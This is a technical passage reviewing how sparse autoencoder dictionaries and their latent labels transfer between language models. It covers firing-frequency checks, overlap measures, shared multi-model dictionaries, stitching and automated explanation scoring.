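$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

If a latent never fires in $N$ tokens, its frequency is below about $3/N$ with 95 percent confidence. *Llama Scope* counts inactive latents on a sample of 100,000 tokens, which gives a bound of 3 in 100,000. The average frequency in the GPT-4o dictionary just described is about the same (64 divided by 2.1 million), so a latent that fires at that rate would have about a 1 in 20 chance of never firing in such a sample and so being counted as inactive.

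Larger samples have the same problem to a lesser degree. *Jumping Ahead* (2024), which introduced JumpReLU dictionaries, calls a latent dead if it fires on fewer than 1 in 10 million tokens. Its frequency statistics come from 10,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 10 million tokens. A latent that never fired in such a sample could still have a true firing rate almost three times that threshold.

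A latent that fires on $n$ tokens in the source model and none in the target may be silent in the target by chance. If a firing that occurs in only one model were equally likely to occur in either, the chance that all $n$ would occur in the source would be $2^{-n}$, or about 3 percent for five firings. With 65,536 latents, each needs at least 16 source firings to keep the expected number wrongly judged dead to one or fewer. When firings come in bursts, it is safer to count documents instead of tokens.

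A latent may also never fire because the text lacks its concept. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes a latent for "elevation of the hemidiaphragm", a finding on chest X-rays. It fired on 159 of 500,000 samples and was among the most interpretable in the dictionary. On web text or ordinary chats it would probably never fire in any model. Running the source model on the same text identifies these cases, because the latent does not fire there either. Such a latent is untested, and testing it requires passages on which it fires in the source model.

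Third, the target's activations may have shifted so that the latent's pre-activation still rises on the right passages but no longer reaches the threshold. This is easy to recognise from saved pre-activations, which are still higher on the passages that used to activate the latent than on the rest. In a TopK dictionary, the pre-activation may be positive and still never reach the top $k$. Simon and colleagues call such a latent dead by TopK, and call it dead by ReLU if its pre-activation is never positive. A latent that is dead by TopK may fire again under a fixed threshold.

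Simon and colleagues study this mechanism in training, where it can be severe. Some models have dimensions with large, nearly constant values, so the mean activation is long compared with the variation around it. The ratio $\gamma = \|\mu\|/\|\sigma\|$ measures this, with $\sigma$ the vector of standard deviations. For an untrained encoder with random weights, the predicted share of latents dead by ReLU is

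$$P(\text{dead}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad C \approx 4.26 \text{ for } 100{,}000 \text{ samples}.$$

With $\gamma = 1$, hardly any latents are dead. With $\gamma = 15$, roughly the value for the protein model AlphaFold3, the formula gives 39 percent dead, and competition in a TopK dictionary kills many more. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, $\gamma$ predicted the ranking of death rates well (a rank correlation of 0.82 for this kind of death). On AlphaFold3, subtracting the mean before training cut the share of latents that were dead at the start from 98 percent to under 5 percent.

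These numbers don't carry over to transfer. A trained dictionary's biases already fit the source model's mean, so the difference between the two models' means is what matters after transfer, and its encoder vectors are no longer random. The worst cases were also protein and vision models, while a dictionary without dead latents could be trained on every language model in the study. The mechanism still applies, because a constant offset silences latents that point away from it and makes latents that point along it fire on every input. If dead and newly dense latents appear together after a transfer, an offset is the first suspect. One can test this by computing $w_i \cdot (\mu_T - \mu_S)$ for each latent, dividing by the standard deviation of its pre-activation, and checking whether the result predicts the log ratios.

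Finally, the conversion may have lost the latent's direction. A stitched dictionary reads only a subspace of a wider target model. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions and GPT-2 medium has 1,024, so a dictionary transferred from small to medium cannot read at least 256 of them. Chen and colleagues say this restriction partly explains why their stitched dictionaries reconstruct poorly. If the target represents a feature mostly in the dimensions that the dictionary cannot read, the feature's latent gets little or no signal, and adjusting the threshold will not help.

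A stitch can also stop a latent from firing if it only partly recovers the latent's direction. A map fitted by least squares gives predictions that vary less than the true values. If it accounts for half the variance of a latent's score, the standard deviation of the translated score is $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$ of the original, so a threshold that was 3 standard deviations above the mean is now 4.24 above it. Under the normal model, the frequency drops from 1 token in 740 to about 1 in 90,000. Chen and colleagues' stitches have an extra penalty for round trips, so this calculation is only approximate for them, but it suggests that stitched latents should fire too rarely by default, and that rare latents should be affected most.

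A low number of dead latents can accompany either good or poor reconstruction. In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, the shared dictionary had no dead latents on its four original models or on OLMo, which was added later, and it reconstructed OLMo well. In the Gemma pair of the course project, the share of dead latents fell from 48.1 percent in the base model to 0.1 percent in the fine-tuned one, but explained variance fell from 0.97 to −10.27. Thousands of latents became active because the activations had moved into regions that the dictionary had never been trained on. In a sample of 100 of these latents, no activation exceeded 1.1. The project concludes that their directions are only slightly off and that a little further training would correct them. However, a small offset in the mean would produce the same weak firing without any change of direction, and the published figures can't distinguish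 between these explanations.

### Latents that fire almost everywhere

A latent is usually called dense if it fires on more than 10 percent of tokens. *Jumping Ahead* uses this cut-off and a looser one of 1 percent. In each of its dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B, fewer than 0.06 percent of latents exceeded the 10 percent cut-off, or about 80 in a dictionary of 131,000. *Llama Scope* aims to keep latents above the 10 percent cut-off to less than 2 percent of the dictionary. Its dictionaries would always meet that target, because with 50 latents active per token, fewer than 500 can fire on more than 10 percent of tokens, and 500 is only 1.5 percent of its smaller dictionaries.

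A sensible rule counts a latent as newly dense if it fires more than 10 percent of the time in the target and less than 1 percent in the source. A single cut-off at 10 percent would also include a latent that went from 9 to 11 percent. Under the normal model, going from 1 to 10 percent takes a shift of just over one standard deviation.

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether dense latents are by-products of training, as many researchers have thought. They removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from Gemma 2 2B's activations and trained a new dictionary on what was left. Very few dense latents formed in the new dictionary. When they instead removed the subspace of an equal number of sparse latents, dense latents formed as before. The dense signals must therefore be present in the model itself.

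Sun and colleagues then worked out what some of these latents encode:

- Position: the distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text.
- Word class: whether a token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb, or a function word such as "the".
- The next token's first letter. In the last layer, latents of this type made up 20 percent of the dense ones.
- The model's uncertainty about the next token. Removing one such latent's direction changed the entropy of the output far more than removing a random latent's.
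- The first principal component, the direction along which activations vary most.
- The current topic, whatever it happens to be. One pair of latents separated casino facts from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

The last group is a problem for label transfer because these latents may have no fixed subject even in the source model. Sun and colleagues steered the model with them and had a language model judge how the output related to example texts. The relation was unclear in 2 to 5 percent of cases when the examples came from the same text, but in 53 to 80 percent when they came from other texts. More than half of all dense latents remain unexplained.

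Density alone doesn't invalidate a label. The radiology study found no correlation between how often a latent fired and how well its description predicted its activations, although it covered only one dictionary for a specialised model. But a label such as "contract law" is very unlikely to be right for a latent that fires on a third of general text. Dense latents also account for a disproportionate share of activation. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared hundreds of dictionaries and found that the ten most frequent latents typically supplied 7.8 percent of the total activation on an input, and more than 30 percent in some dictionaries.

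A newly dense latent may be responding to a real signal or just to a constant offset. A first test is to subtract the difference between the models' mean activations from the target's activations and count again how often the latent fires. If it returns to roughly its old frequency, the offset explains the change.

Sun and colleagues found that most latents firing on more than 30 percent of tokens come in pairs with nearly opposite encoder and decoder vectors, so each pair represents the two directions along one line. An offset shifts the pre-activations of the two members in opposite directions, because $w_j \approx -w_i$ implies $w_j \cdot (\mu_T - \mu_S) \approx -w_i \cdot (\mu_T - \mu_S)$. If one member starts firing on nearly every token and its partner stops firing, an offset is the likely cause, because a real dense signal would keep switching between the two.

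If recentring doesn't help, one can look for something the latent tracks. To test for position, Sun and colleagues correlated each latent's direction with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break and the start of the text, and counted an absolute rank correlation above 0.4 as a match. A latent that matches nothing may still be real, since they could not explain many of the dense latents.

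Ablating a latent by setting it to zero removes its constant part as well as its signal, so damage to the model's predictions doesn't prove that the latent carries content. Setting it to its average activation removes only the signal. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that in models with one dominant direction of variance, 38 to 106 latents jointly rebuild that direction, and their other components cancel out. Zeroing one of these latents breaks the cancellation, so it looks important even though it mostly offsets the others. In four models, removing only the components outside the dominant direction reproduced 88 to 100 percent of the damage from zeroing.

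The squared cosine between a latent's decoder vector and the first principal component identifies these latents. It is at least 0.01 to 0.03 for them, depending on the model, and close to zero for ordinary latents. The first token alone can make this component dominant. In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out that token reduces the component's share of the variance from 97 to 3 percent, while in Qwen2.5-7B the share stays at 99.7 percent.

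### Recentring and new thresholds

If an offset is the problem, it is easy to correct. With $\Delta = \mu_T - \mu_S$, one subtracts $\Delta$ from the target's activation before the encoder and adds it back after the decoder. This changes only the biases:

$$b_e' = b_e - \Delta W_e, \qquad b_d' = b_d + \Delta.$$

Recentring is the simplest possible stitch, with both matrices equal to the identity and offsets of $-\Delta$ and $+\Delta$. A fully trained stitch already includes this correction, so recentring matters mainly for direct reuse. Simon and colleagues by default centre activations on the geometric median for training, because it works better than the mean in some models. It is also less sensitive to tokens with outlier norms.

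A more thorough correction ranks the target model's tokens by each latent's pre-activation and sets a new threshold for that latent, so that it fires as often as it did in the source model. This always succeeds, even for a random direction, which can be made to fire on exactly 0.135 percent of tokens. The recalibrated frequency is therefore no evidence of whether the latent kept its meaning.

The two corrections differ in how freely they can fit the firing frequencies. Recentring uses the same vector $\Delta$ for all latents, a few thousand numbers computed without looking at the latents. If it returns thousands of frequencies to their old values, that is evidence that the directions have kept their roles. New thresholds add one free number per latent, which is enough to fit each frequency exactly whether or not the direction has kept its role.

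Whether a latent that needs such help has survived depends on how people will use the dictionary. If they reuse it directly with the original biases, the latent has failed, because a monitor built on it would miss what it should detect or fire on nearly everything. In a recentred dictionary, the latent can count as having survived if it passes the other checks, because its vectors are unchanged and it responds to the same departure from the model's average. There is more reason to doubt a latent that needs its own threshold. The only evidence for its survival would be that it still ranks the right passages highest. Neither correction can affect that ranking, because adding a constant to a latent's pre-activation or moving its threshold leaves the tokens in the same order. Passages used to set the threshold should not appear in the test.

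It is best to report how many latents keep their frequency without adjustment, how many more keep it after recentring, and how many need their own thresholds. Further training would blur these categories. When Kissane and colleagues briefly trained their Mistral dictionary on the chat model, the number of active latents fell from 170 to 86 (outlier-norm tokens included), but the training could change the vectors as well as the biases.

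### The same frequency with a different subject

A stable firing frequency is weaker evidence than a changed one. Zhang and Wang describe a hypothetical latent that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01 percent of tokens. Suppose each accounts for half of the latent's firings. If the latent stopped firing on Socrates in the target model and fired equally often on San Francisco instead, its log ratio would be zero even though half of its firings would be on a different subject.

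A latent's frequency is some evidence of its identity. *Position* (2025), a paper on the consistency of dictionaries, found that latents that matched between two training runs on Pythia-160M tended to have similar frequencies. But similar frequencies don't show that two latents match, because any large dictionary has many latents with nearly the same frequency. Suppose the base-10 logarithms of the frequencies have a standard deviation of 0.7. Two latents picked at random would then have frequencies within a factor of two of each other 24 percent of the time, so a check that allows a factor of two would pass about a quarter of the latents even if the transfer had completely scrambled their meanings.

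One can easily get the actual figure for a given dictionary by shuffling the target model's latents, comparing each source latent's frequency with that of its random partner, and counting how many pairs pass. Many papers publish the frequencies as a histogram, which can't reveal scrambling because it looks the same however the latents are reordered.

A TopK dictionary fixes the number of latents active per token, so even the total can't show a change. Galichin and colleagues found that on the tokens where the base and chat models diverged most, the latents active in each only partly overlapped, although exactly 100 were active per token in both.

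## Do the same passages activate the latent in both models?

The hypothetical latent that fires on San Francisco instead of Socrates after transfer keeps its firing frequency, but a token-by-token comparison reveals the switch. Only mentions of Los Angeles activate the latent in both models, and they make up half of its firings in each. The comparison needs no labels, only both models' activations on matched tokens. Summarising the result is harder, because the three usual measures can disagree completely about the same latent.

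### Three measures of agreement

Let $A_S$ and $A_T$ be the sets of matched tokens on which a latent fires in the source and target models. The Jaccard overlap divides the number of tokens that activate it in both models by the number that activate it in at least one:

$$J = \frac{|A_S \cap A_T|}{|A_S \cup A_T|}.$$

It is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they are disjoint. For the Socrates latent it is 1/3.

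Top-$k$ overlap looks only at the strongest activations. If $T_S$ and $T_T$ are the $k$ tokens with the highest activation in each model, the overlap is

$$O_k = |T_S \cap T_T|,$$

usually with $k = 50$. The correlation uses the activations themselves, over all matched tokens:

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(f^S, f^T)}{\sigma_S\,\sigma_T}.$$

Most of these activations are zero. Ognev and colleagues keep the zeros because leaving out tokens that activate the latent in only one model would hide real disagreements.

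The table shows what the measures give for three invented latents on a million tokens.

| Case | Top-50 overlap | Jaccard overlap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-ties: the same 1,000 tokens activate the latent at about 5 in both models, with small random differences | 2.5 on average | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Lower threshold: the tokens keep their order, but the latent fires on 2,000 in the target instead of 1,000 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
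| Shared core: 10 tokens reach 100 in both models, and 1,000 others reach about 1, but a different 1,000 in each model | 10 | 0.005 | 0.99 |

(The differences in the near-tie case have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the correlation for the lower threshold assumes that activations fall off exponentially above it.)

The Jaccard overlap counts a barely positive activation as much as a strong one. It also can't exceed the ratio of the smaller number of firings to the larger. If a latent has a lower threshold in the target, so that it fires on all the same tokens as in the source but twice as often overall, it scores at most 0.5. It is therefore useful to also report the share of the smaller set that lies inside the larger one, $|A_S \cap A_T| / \min(|A_S|, |A_T|)$, which is 100 percent in this case.

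The correlation has the opposite weakness. In the shared-core case, ten strong activations account for nearly all the variance, so the correlation is 0.99 even though 1,000 of the latent's 1,010 firings have moved to other tokens. A uniform change of scale does not affect the correlation, which is usually an advantage after a transfer.

### Near-ties at the top of the list

The near-tie case is the most misleading one, since nothing about the latent has changed. When 1,000 tokens activate it almost equally, tiny differences decide which 50 come out on top. A token from the source model's list then has a 50 in 1,000 chance of appearing in the target's list, and 50 such tokens give an expected overlap of

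$$50 \times \frac{50}{1{,}000} = 2.5.$$

This will happen often with latents for a single word. A latent for "should" may respond about equally to thousands of occurrences, and someone who looks only at the overlap count would reject it.

One remedy is to count how many of the source model's top 50 tokens activate the latent in the target at all, instead of how many are also in the target's top 50. In the example, all 50 do. Ognev and colleagues use this response rate for some of their latents. It needs to be compared with the latent's overall firing frequency in the target, because a latent that fires on half of all tokens will fire on about half of any list of tokens. Another option is to take the average rank of the source's top tokens in the target. In the example, they would all rank among the top 1,000 of a million.

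Another approach compares what the top examples are about. *SPARC* (2025), a method that trains one dictionary across several models, uses labelled images and counts how often each label $c$ occurs among a latent's top examples in each model. With $a_c$ and $b_c$ for the two counts, the score is a generalised Jaccard overlap:

$$\frac{\sum_c \min(a_c, b_c)}{\sum_c \max(a_c, b_c)}.$$

If the top 50 images are 30 dogs and 20 cats in one model and 20 dogs and 30 cats in the other, the score is 40/60, or 0.67, even if no image appears in both lists. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) also treats agreement on individual inputs and consistency of the concept as separate properties. But text rarely comes with class labels like these, and coarse labels would miss a shift from contract law to criminal law.

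### Passages, duplicates and weak activations

The tokens in a top-50 list are rarely 50 independent observations, because web text is full of repeated notices, menus and tables. If a latent's strongest activations all come from copies of one copyright notice, an overlap of 50 is evidence from only one passage. It is best to remove near-duplicates before running the models, allow only a few tokens per document, and report how many distinct passages the list contains. For four latents that Ognev and colleagues examined closely, the top 50 tokens came from 30 to 43 distinct passages per model. In one model, the fifth and tenth strongest activations of a latent for hedging came from the same sentence.

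Counting shared tokens can also be too strict. If a latent activates on "United" in one model and on "States" in the other, the token overlap is zero even though both respond to the same phrase. Counting shared passages fixes this but increases the overlap expected by chance. Two random lists of 50 tokens from a 300,000-token text share 0.008 tokens on average. If the text consists of 3,000 passages of 100 tokens, and each list takes its tokens from 50 different passages, the lists share 0.8 passages on average. A good compromise is to count tokens as matching if they are within a few tokens of each other.

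The strongest activations are also a small and unusual sample. In the dictionary that Ognev and colleagues trained, a typical well-correlated latent fires on 1,359 of 300,000 tokens, so its top 50 cover less than 4 percent of its firings. A latent might respond most strongly to contracts in both models while its weaker activations move from legal prose to business news. A sample from the whole range would catch this:

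1. Sort the tokens on which the latent fires in the source model by activation, and split them into ten equal groups.
2. Draw the same number from each group, with at most one token per document, and add some tokens on which the latent is silent.
3. Record whether each token activates the latent in the target model, and how strongly.
4. Repeat the procedure with the models swapped.

The last step is essential because a sample drawn only from passages that activate the Socrates latent in the source model would show that the latent had stopped responding to Socrates, but not that it had started responding to San Francisco.

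### What counts as a high score

An overlap means little without knowing what unrelated latents would score. If two unrelated latents each fire on a share $p$ of tokens, their expected Jaccard overlap is about

$$\frac{p^2}{2p - p^2} = \frac{p}{2 - p}.$$

This is 0.005 for latents that fire on 1 percent of tokens, 0.05 at 10 percent and 0.33 at 50 percent.

Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, show what can go wrong without such a baseline. They compared separately trained dictionaries for Pythia-70m and Mamba-130m, a model that compresses earlier text into a fixed-size state instead of attending to it. They ran both models on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia and paired each of the 12,288 Mamba latents with the Pythia latent that had the highest Jaccard overlap with it. All but three pairs scored above 0.35,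 which the paper calls strong alignment.

However, the highest score was only 0.41, and Nagaraj and colleagues based the cut-off of 0.35 on the observed scores. They acknowledge that they have no baseline. Two unrelated latents that each fire on 55 percent of tokens would score 0.38, and choosing the best of 32,768 candidates raises scores further. Nearly all the scores lie between 0.35 and 0.41, which is also strange because real matches should range from poor to almost perfect. The result therefore doesn't show that the latents correspond.

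The paper also says that one Pythia latent responds to a single thing, while the matching Mamba latent responds to a mixture. The evidence for the Pythia latent is three nearly identical table rows that all contain the time 5:00, so they should count as about one observation.

Shuffling gives a better baseline. Ognev and colleagues randomly swapped latents with others of similar frequency and recomputed their measures, repeating this 100 times. The shuffled latents had a correlation of about 0 and a top-50 overlap of 0. But they scored 3.65 out of 4 on a measure of how evenly four models use a latent, which makes the real score of 3.88 much less impressive.

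The result also depends on whether a study averages over tokens or over latents. *One Adapter Pair per Model* compares the sets of 32 latents that fire in two models on the same token. The mean Jaccard overlap was 0.59 to 0.61 for every pair of models, or about 24 shared latents out of 32, against a chance level of about 0.001. Overlap was as high for pairs that included OLMo, the model added after training. This is good evidence that the shared dictionary works on the whole, but an average over tokens gives most weight to the latents that fire most, so thousands of rare latents could fail without lowering it much. For individual latents, the paper reports overlap for only two illustrations, 0.85 for cardinal numbers and 0.82 for nationalities.

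Ognev and colleagues found this problem when they trained a dictionary for four language models with the *SPARC* method. On an average token, 49 of the 128 latents active in each model were common to all four, but the median top-50 overlap for individual latents was 0. A core of about 7,600 frequent latents agreed across the models, while the rare ones, which make up most of the dictionary, showed no measurable agreement.

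### One dictionary for four models

The fullest per-latent results come from Ognev and colleagues' own shared dictionary. It has 32,768 latents, 128 of which fire on each token, and covers the base versions of Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. The activations come from about 85 percent of the way through each network and span 4 million aligned tokens of educational web text.

During training, all four models use the same set $I$ of active latents on a given token. If $a_m$ is the vector of latent activations that model $m$'s encoder produces before selection, then

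$$I = \begin{cases} \mathrm{TopK}_{128}\!\left(\sum_m a_m / \|a_m\|\right) & \text{half of the time,} \\ \mathrm{TopK}_{128}(a_u) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $u$ is a model picked at random. In the first line the models vote jointly. Dividing by the length of $a_m$ gives them equal weight, which matters because the lengths of their activation vectors differ by a factor of about a thousand. In an earlier and smaller run without this step, Gemma supplied 93 percent of the vote. The second line prepares each model to choose latents alone, as it must when someone uses the dictionary on just one model.

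One term in the loss measures how well each model's latents reconstruct its own activations, and another measures how well they reconstruct the other models' activations through those models' decoders. The second term trains each numbered latent to have the same role in every model. A third, small term revives dead latents.

The results below come from 300,000 tokens outside the training data, with latents selected separately for each model. For comparison, Ognev and colleagues also trained a separate dictionary on each model and paired each latent with its most correlated latent in another model's dictionary.

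| Measure | Shared dictionary | Separate dictionaries, matched afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Median correlation | 0.785 | 0.428 |
| Latents with a correlation above 0.5 | 86% | 35% |
| Median top-50 overlap between two models | 31.5 | 13.5 |

The paper's main text gives 31.5 as the number of tokens shared by all four models, but its appendix shows that 31.5 is the median over pairs of models. The overlap across all four was 26 of 50, measured on 100,000 tokens and only for the 6,869 latents that fired at least 50 times in every model. This is still far above chance, and 97 percent of those latents shared at least 10 tokens.

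Overlap counts from samples of different sizes are hard to compare. On the 100,000 tokens, the overlap between two models was 37. In a larger sample, the top 50 are a smaller and more extreme share of a latent's firings, so small differences between models push more tokens off the list. The set of latents also differed, so the size of this effect is unclear. Setting $k$ to a fixed share of the firings, such as the top 10 percent, would make the overlaps easier to compare.

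The models also agree on text the dictionary was not trained on. On Wikipedia, the median correlation was 0.72 and the overlap across all four models was 21 of 50. Ognev and colleagues call this essentially unchanged, although both numbers are somewhat lower.

About 3 percent of latents had correlations near zero. These latents fired rarely, with a median of 76 firings in 300,000 tokens, and accounted for 0.1 percent of all firings. They hardly affect reconstruction, but the transfer has failed for anyone who needs one of them to detect a rare kind of text.

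### Did training create the agreement?

One objection is that the models agree because they were trained to. The same latents fire in the models because they share one selection, and the cross-reconstruction term rewards activations that another model's decoder can use. Ognev and colleagues accept that training directly optimises two of their three criteria, namely which latents are selected and how strongly they fire, but they offer several replies to the objection.

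The most convincing evidence is that a latent's activations in the two models still agree on new text when the active latents are selected separately for each model. Joint training doesn't guarantee this. The *SPARC*-trained dictionary had a higher median correlation under joint selection (0.94 against 0.90), but its median correlation fell to zero under separate selection.

Ognev and colleagues also looked at the encoders' raw responses, which don't depend on the selection step. They examined the 66 latents that only one model seemed to use and that had little or no measurable correlation to the other models. For 41 of them, the other models did respond on the tokens where the first model responded most strongly. Only 24 latents, or 0.07 percent of the dictionary, responded in one model alone, 21 of them in Gemma. The decoder vectors also agree across models more than shuffled ones do, but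 Ognev and colleagues describe this evidence as weaker.

They add that training never directly optimised what the latents mean, and they scored written labels across models as a separate test. Finally, they cite a test on models attached after the dictionary was frozen, to which they think the objection does not apply.

Their ablation partly supports the objection. In the earlier, smaller setup, removing the cross-reconstruction term cut the median top-50 overlap from 20 to 10 and the correlation from 0.87 to 0.70. A good part of the agreement therefore depends on a training objective that direct reuse lacks. Attaching a model later doesn't fully answer the objection, because the new encoder learns from the latents selected by the original models.

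### Attaching a model to the frozen dictionary

To test attachment, Ognev and colleagues left out each of the four models in turn, trained the dictionary on the other three, and fitted an encoder and a decoder for the missing one. On average, the attached model had a correlation of 0.785 and an overlap of 31.5 with the original models, the same as when they trained the dictionary on all four. Ognev and colleagues also attached models from outside the original group. The table gives medians over latents, and the last column divides each model's explained variance by that of its native dictionary.

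| Attached model | Method | Correlation | Top-50 overlap | Explained variance relative to native |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | Trained encoder and decoder | 0.785 | 32.0 | 0.98 |
| Gemma-3-1B | Linear alignment | 0.722 | 29.5 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Trained encoder and decoder | 0.784 | 31.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Linear alignment | 0.757 | 30.0 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Trained encoder and decoder | 0.786 | 31.0 | 1.01 |

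The Qwen3.5 result is notable because three quarters of that model's blocks use linear attention, which none of the original four models use. The Llama result is closest to the usual case of moving labels from base models to a chat model. But it covers only one chat model, whose base version was already in the group, and the test text was web pages, not conversations.

The difference between the two methods matters most for checking a transfer. Linear alignment works much like a stitch: it fits maps between Gemma's and Qwen3's activations without any reference to latents, and uses Qwen3's encoder and decoder. Judged by explained variance, this is a poor transfer, with 0.69 of the native score against 0.98 for the trained encoder and decoder. Judged by the top 50 tokens, it is almost as good, with 29.5 against 32.0. (The overlap leaves out the comparison with Qwen3 itself, which the method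 would inflate.)

A likely explanation is that only the map into Qwen3's space affects which latents fire. Reconstruction also depends on the map back to Gemma's space, where anything in Gemma's activations that Qwen3's cannot express is lost. The toy example of recipes and court rulings showed that labels can be wrong while reconstruction looks fine. Here reconstruction is poor, but most of the strongest examples are still the right ones, so low explained variance alone is not enough reason to discard every label. The correlation fell further than the overlap, though, which suggests that the weaker activations were damaged more.

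The linear map also addresses the objection about training better. It was never trained to activate any latent, and it lost only 2.5 of the 50 tokens. It addresses the objection only partially, since its target, Qwen3's encoder, was trained to agree with the other models.

Such tests should match the way people will use the dictionary, as one failed attempt shows. Ognev and colleagues first trained Qwen3.5's encoder using only the latents that the original models selected. The model did well when given those selections. When it had to select latents on its own, it reached just 43 percent of the native explained variance, compared with 97 percent after it was trained to do so.

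### Which latents survive a stitch?

Medians don't reveal what kinds of latent transfer well. Chen and colleagues looked at this for their stitch from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium. For each latent they computed an attribution correlation, which combines its activation with its effect on the next token. Let $v_{i,t}$ be the amount by which latent $i$'s decoder vector directly raises the score of token $t$ in the model's output. The attribution correlation is

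$$\mathrm{Corr}_\tau\!\left(f_i^{A}(\tau)\, v^{A}_{i,\,t_{\tau+1}},\;\; f_i^{B}(\tau)\, v^{B}_{i,\,t_{\tau+1}}\right),$$

where $\tau$ runs over positions in the text and $t_{\tau+1}$ is the token that actually comes next. The product is large when the latent fires strongly and favours the right next token. A high correlation requires both the activations and their direct effects to match. A low one does not show which of the two has changed, and a few latents seemed to have changed sign.

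To separate structural latents from semantic ones, Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite each sentence five times, keeping its grammar, function words and punctuation but replacing its content. "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They classified a latent as structural if it fired somewhere in the original and all five rewrites, like one for the last comma in a list, and as semantic otherwise, like one for food.

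Structural latents transferred more consistently than semantic latents, which split into a group that transferred very well and one that hardly transferred. The results for Pythia and Gemma were broadly similar. Chen and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because structural latents fire more often, so their directions carry more of the variance, and a stitch trained to minimise squared error preserves those directions first. They also think that larger models may use their extra dimensions mainly for more specific meanings, which a smaller model would lack.

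The classification is rough, as Chen and colleagues admit. A latent for the word "But" counts as structural because "But" stays in place in every version of the sentence. Frequent latents may also end up in the structural group by chance. In sentences of 20 tokens, a latent that fires at random on 10 percent of tokens has a 46 percent chance of firing in all six versions, while one that fires on 1 percent has almost no chance. Part of the difference between structure and meaning may therefore come from how often the latents fire. Comparing the two groups at equal frequency would show whether it does.

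The paper's steering experiments also suggest that frequency affects transfer. Chen and colleagues computed directions that make a model answer in a given language and moved them from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B. The transferred direction for German produced German answers 83 percent of the time, almost as often as the 9B model's own direction (85 percent). For Greek, the figures were 4 and 87 percent. In general, directions for languages that are more common in web text transferred better. These directions are not SAE latents, but they were transferred with the same kind of map.

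Two latents in GPT-2 small that affect the model's confidence in its prediction, rather than which token it predicts, kept their characteristic properties after the transfer. Another latent makes an attention head in a later layer attend to the marker that opens the text, which effectively switches the head off. In GPT-2 medium, it still did this to one head but had the opposite effect on another. A latent can therefore keep its old role and gain a new one in the target model.

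### Direct reuse on fine-tuned models

There is less per-latent evidence for a dictionary moved unchanged to a fine-tuned model. The course project on fine-tuned versions of Gemma 2B and Mistral-7B measured individual latents, but it is small and early, with one layer per model and 1,000 latents per base and fine-tuned pair. It used latents that fire on between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 tokens and correlated each latent's activations in the two models.

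For Mistral and its mathematics version, the mean correlation was 0.96, and most latents scored above 0.9. For Gemma and its Python version, the mean was 0.39, but about 10 percent of latents still scored above 0.8. Those high scores are surprising in a model where the dictionary's reconstruction had failed completely, and the students were unsure whether they were noise.

Chance is an unlikely explanation, since unrelated sparse latents almost never reach such a correlation, but there are two less interesting explanations. First, the rarest latents fired only two or three times in the sample of 256,000 tokens, so one shared token could decide their score. Second, the students did not exclude tokens with very large activations from this part of the analysis. The two Gemma models had nearly identical activations on the first token of each text, so a latent that fires strongly there would correlate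 well whatever it did on other tokens, as in the shared-core case.

The project also compared each latent's direct effect on the output, using the scores its decoder vector gives to every token in the vocabulary. These scores correlated at 0.95 for Gemma and above 0.999 for Mistral. Direct reuse leaves the decoder vectors unchanged, so the scores can differ only if the matrix that turns activations into output scores has changed. As the students noted in a later correction, the high correlations mainly show that fine-tuning barely changed this matrix, so they are not strong evidence that the latents kept their function. The students did not read the passages that activate the well-correlated Gemma latents, so it remains unknown whether the old labels still describe them.

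## Does an explanation written for the source model still fit the target?

A person could tell whether an old label still fits by reading passages, but a dictionary can have more than 100,000 latents, so researchers automate the work with language models. The same method can test an old label, or explanation, on a new model. The scores need careful interpretation, because they can be low even when a latent has not changed, and they can also fail to reflect a real change.

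### Writing and scoring an explanation

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a procedure that several later studies follow:

1. Run the model and its dictionary on a large sample of text (10 million tokens in the paper) and record where each latent fires.
2. Pick 40 passages of 32 tokens that activate the latent, mark the activating tokens, and list their activations.
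3. Ask a language model, the explainer, for a short description of what the marked tokens have in common.
4. Give the description to a second language model, the judge, along with new passages. Some of them activate the latent, and the judge has to work out which.

The detection score measures how well the judge does in the last step. If half of the passages activate the latent, guessing gives 0.5. In a variant called fuzzing, the judge sees passages with certain tokens marked and decides whether the marks are in the right places. A label that names the right words but ignores their context can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection. If only the detection score falls after a transfer, the latent probably still fires on the same words but in different contexts.

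The choice of passages in step 2 affects the label. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on the strongest activations are often concise but miss the weaker ones, while labels based on an equal draw from ten levels of activation can be too broad to be useful. Passage length matters too. In a large dictionary for Gemma 2 9B, 15 percent of latents never fired on 256-token passages, compared with 5 percent on 1,024-token passages. The passages should therefore be the same length for both models, or some latents will lack examples in one of them.

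Detection is a lenient test when half the passages activate the latent and half don't. Suppose the judge accepts 80 percent of the activating passages and 5 percent of the others. The score is (0.80 + 0.95)/2, or 0.875, which is high even though the label could be far too broad. If the latent fires in one of every 1,000 ordinary passages, the judge would accept about 51 of those 1,000, and on average fewer than one of the 51 would activate the latent.

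Zhang and Wang point out a different problem with drawing the passages at random. A sample may contain no passage that activates a rare latent, and then any label passes if the judge always answers no. Similarly, for a latent that fires almost everywhere, any label can pass if the judge always answers yes. Zhang and Wang instead show the judge three passages, with low, medium and high activations, and ask it to rank them by activation. Guessing succeeds one time in six.

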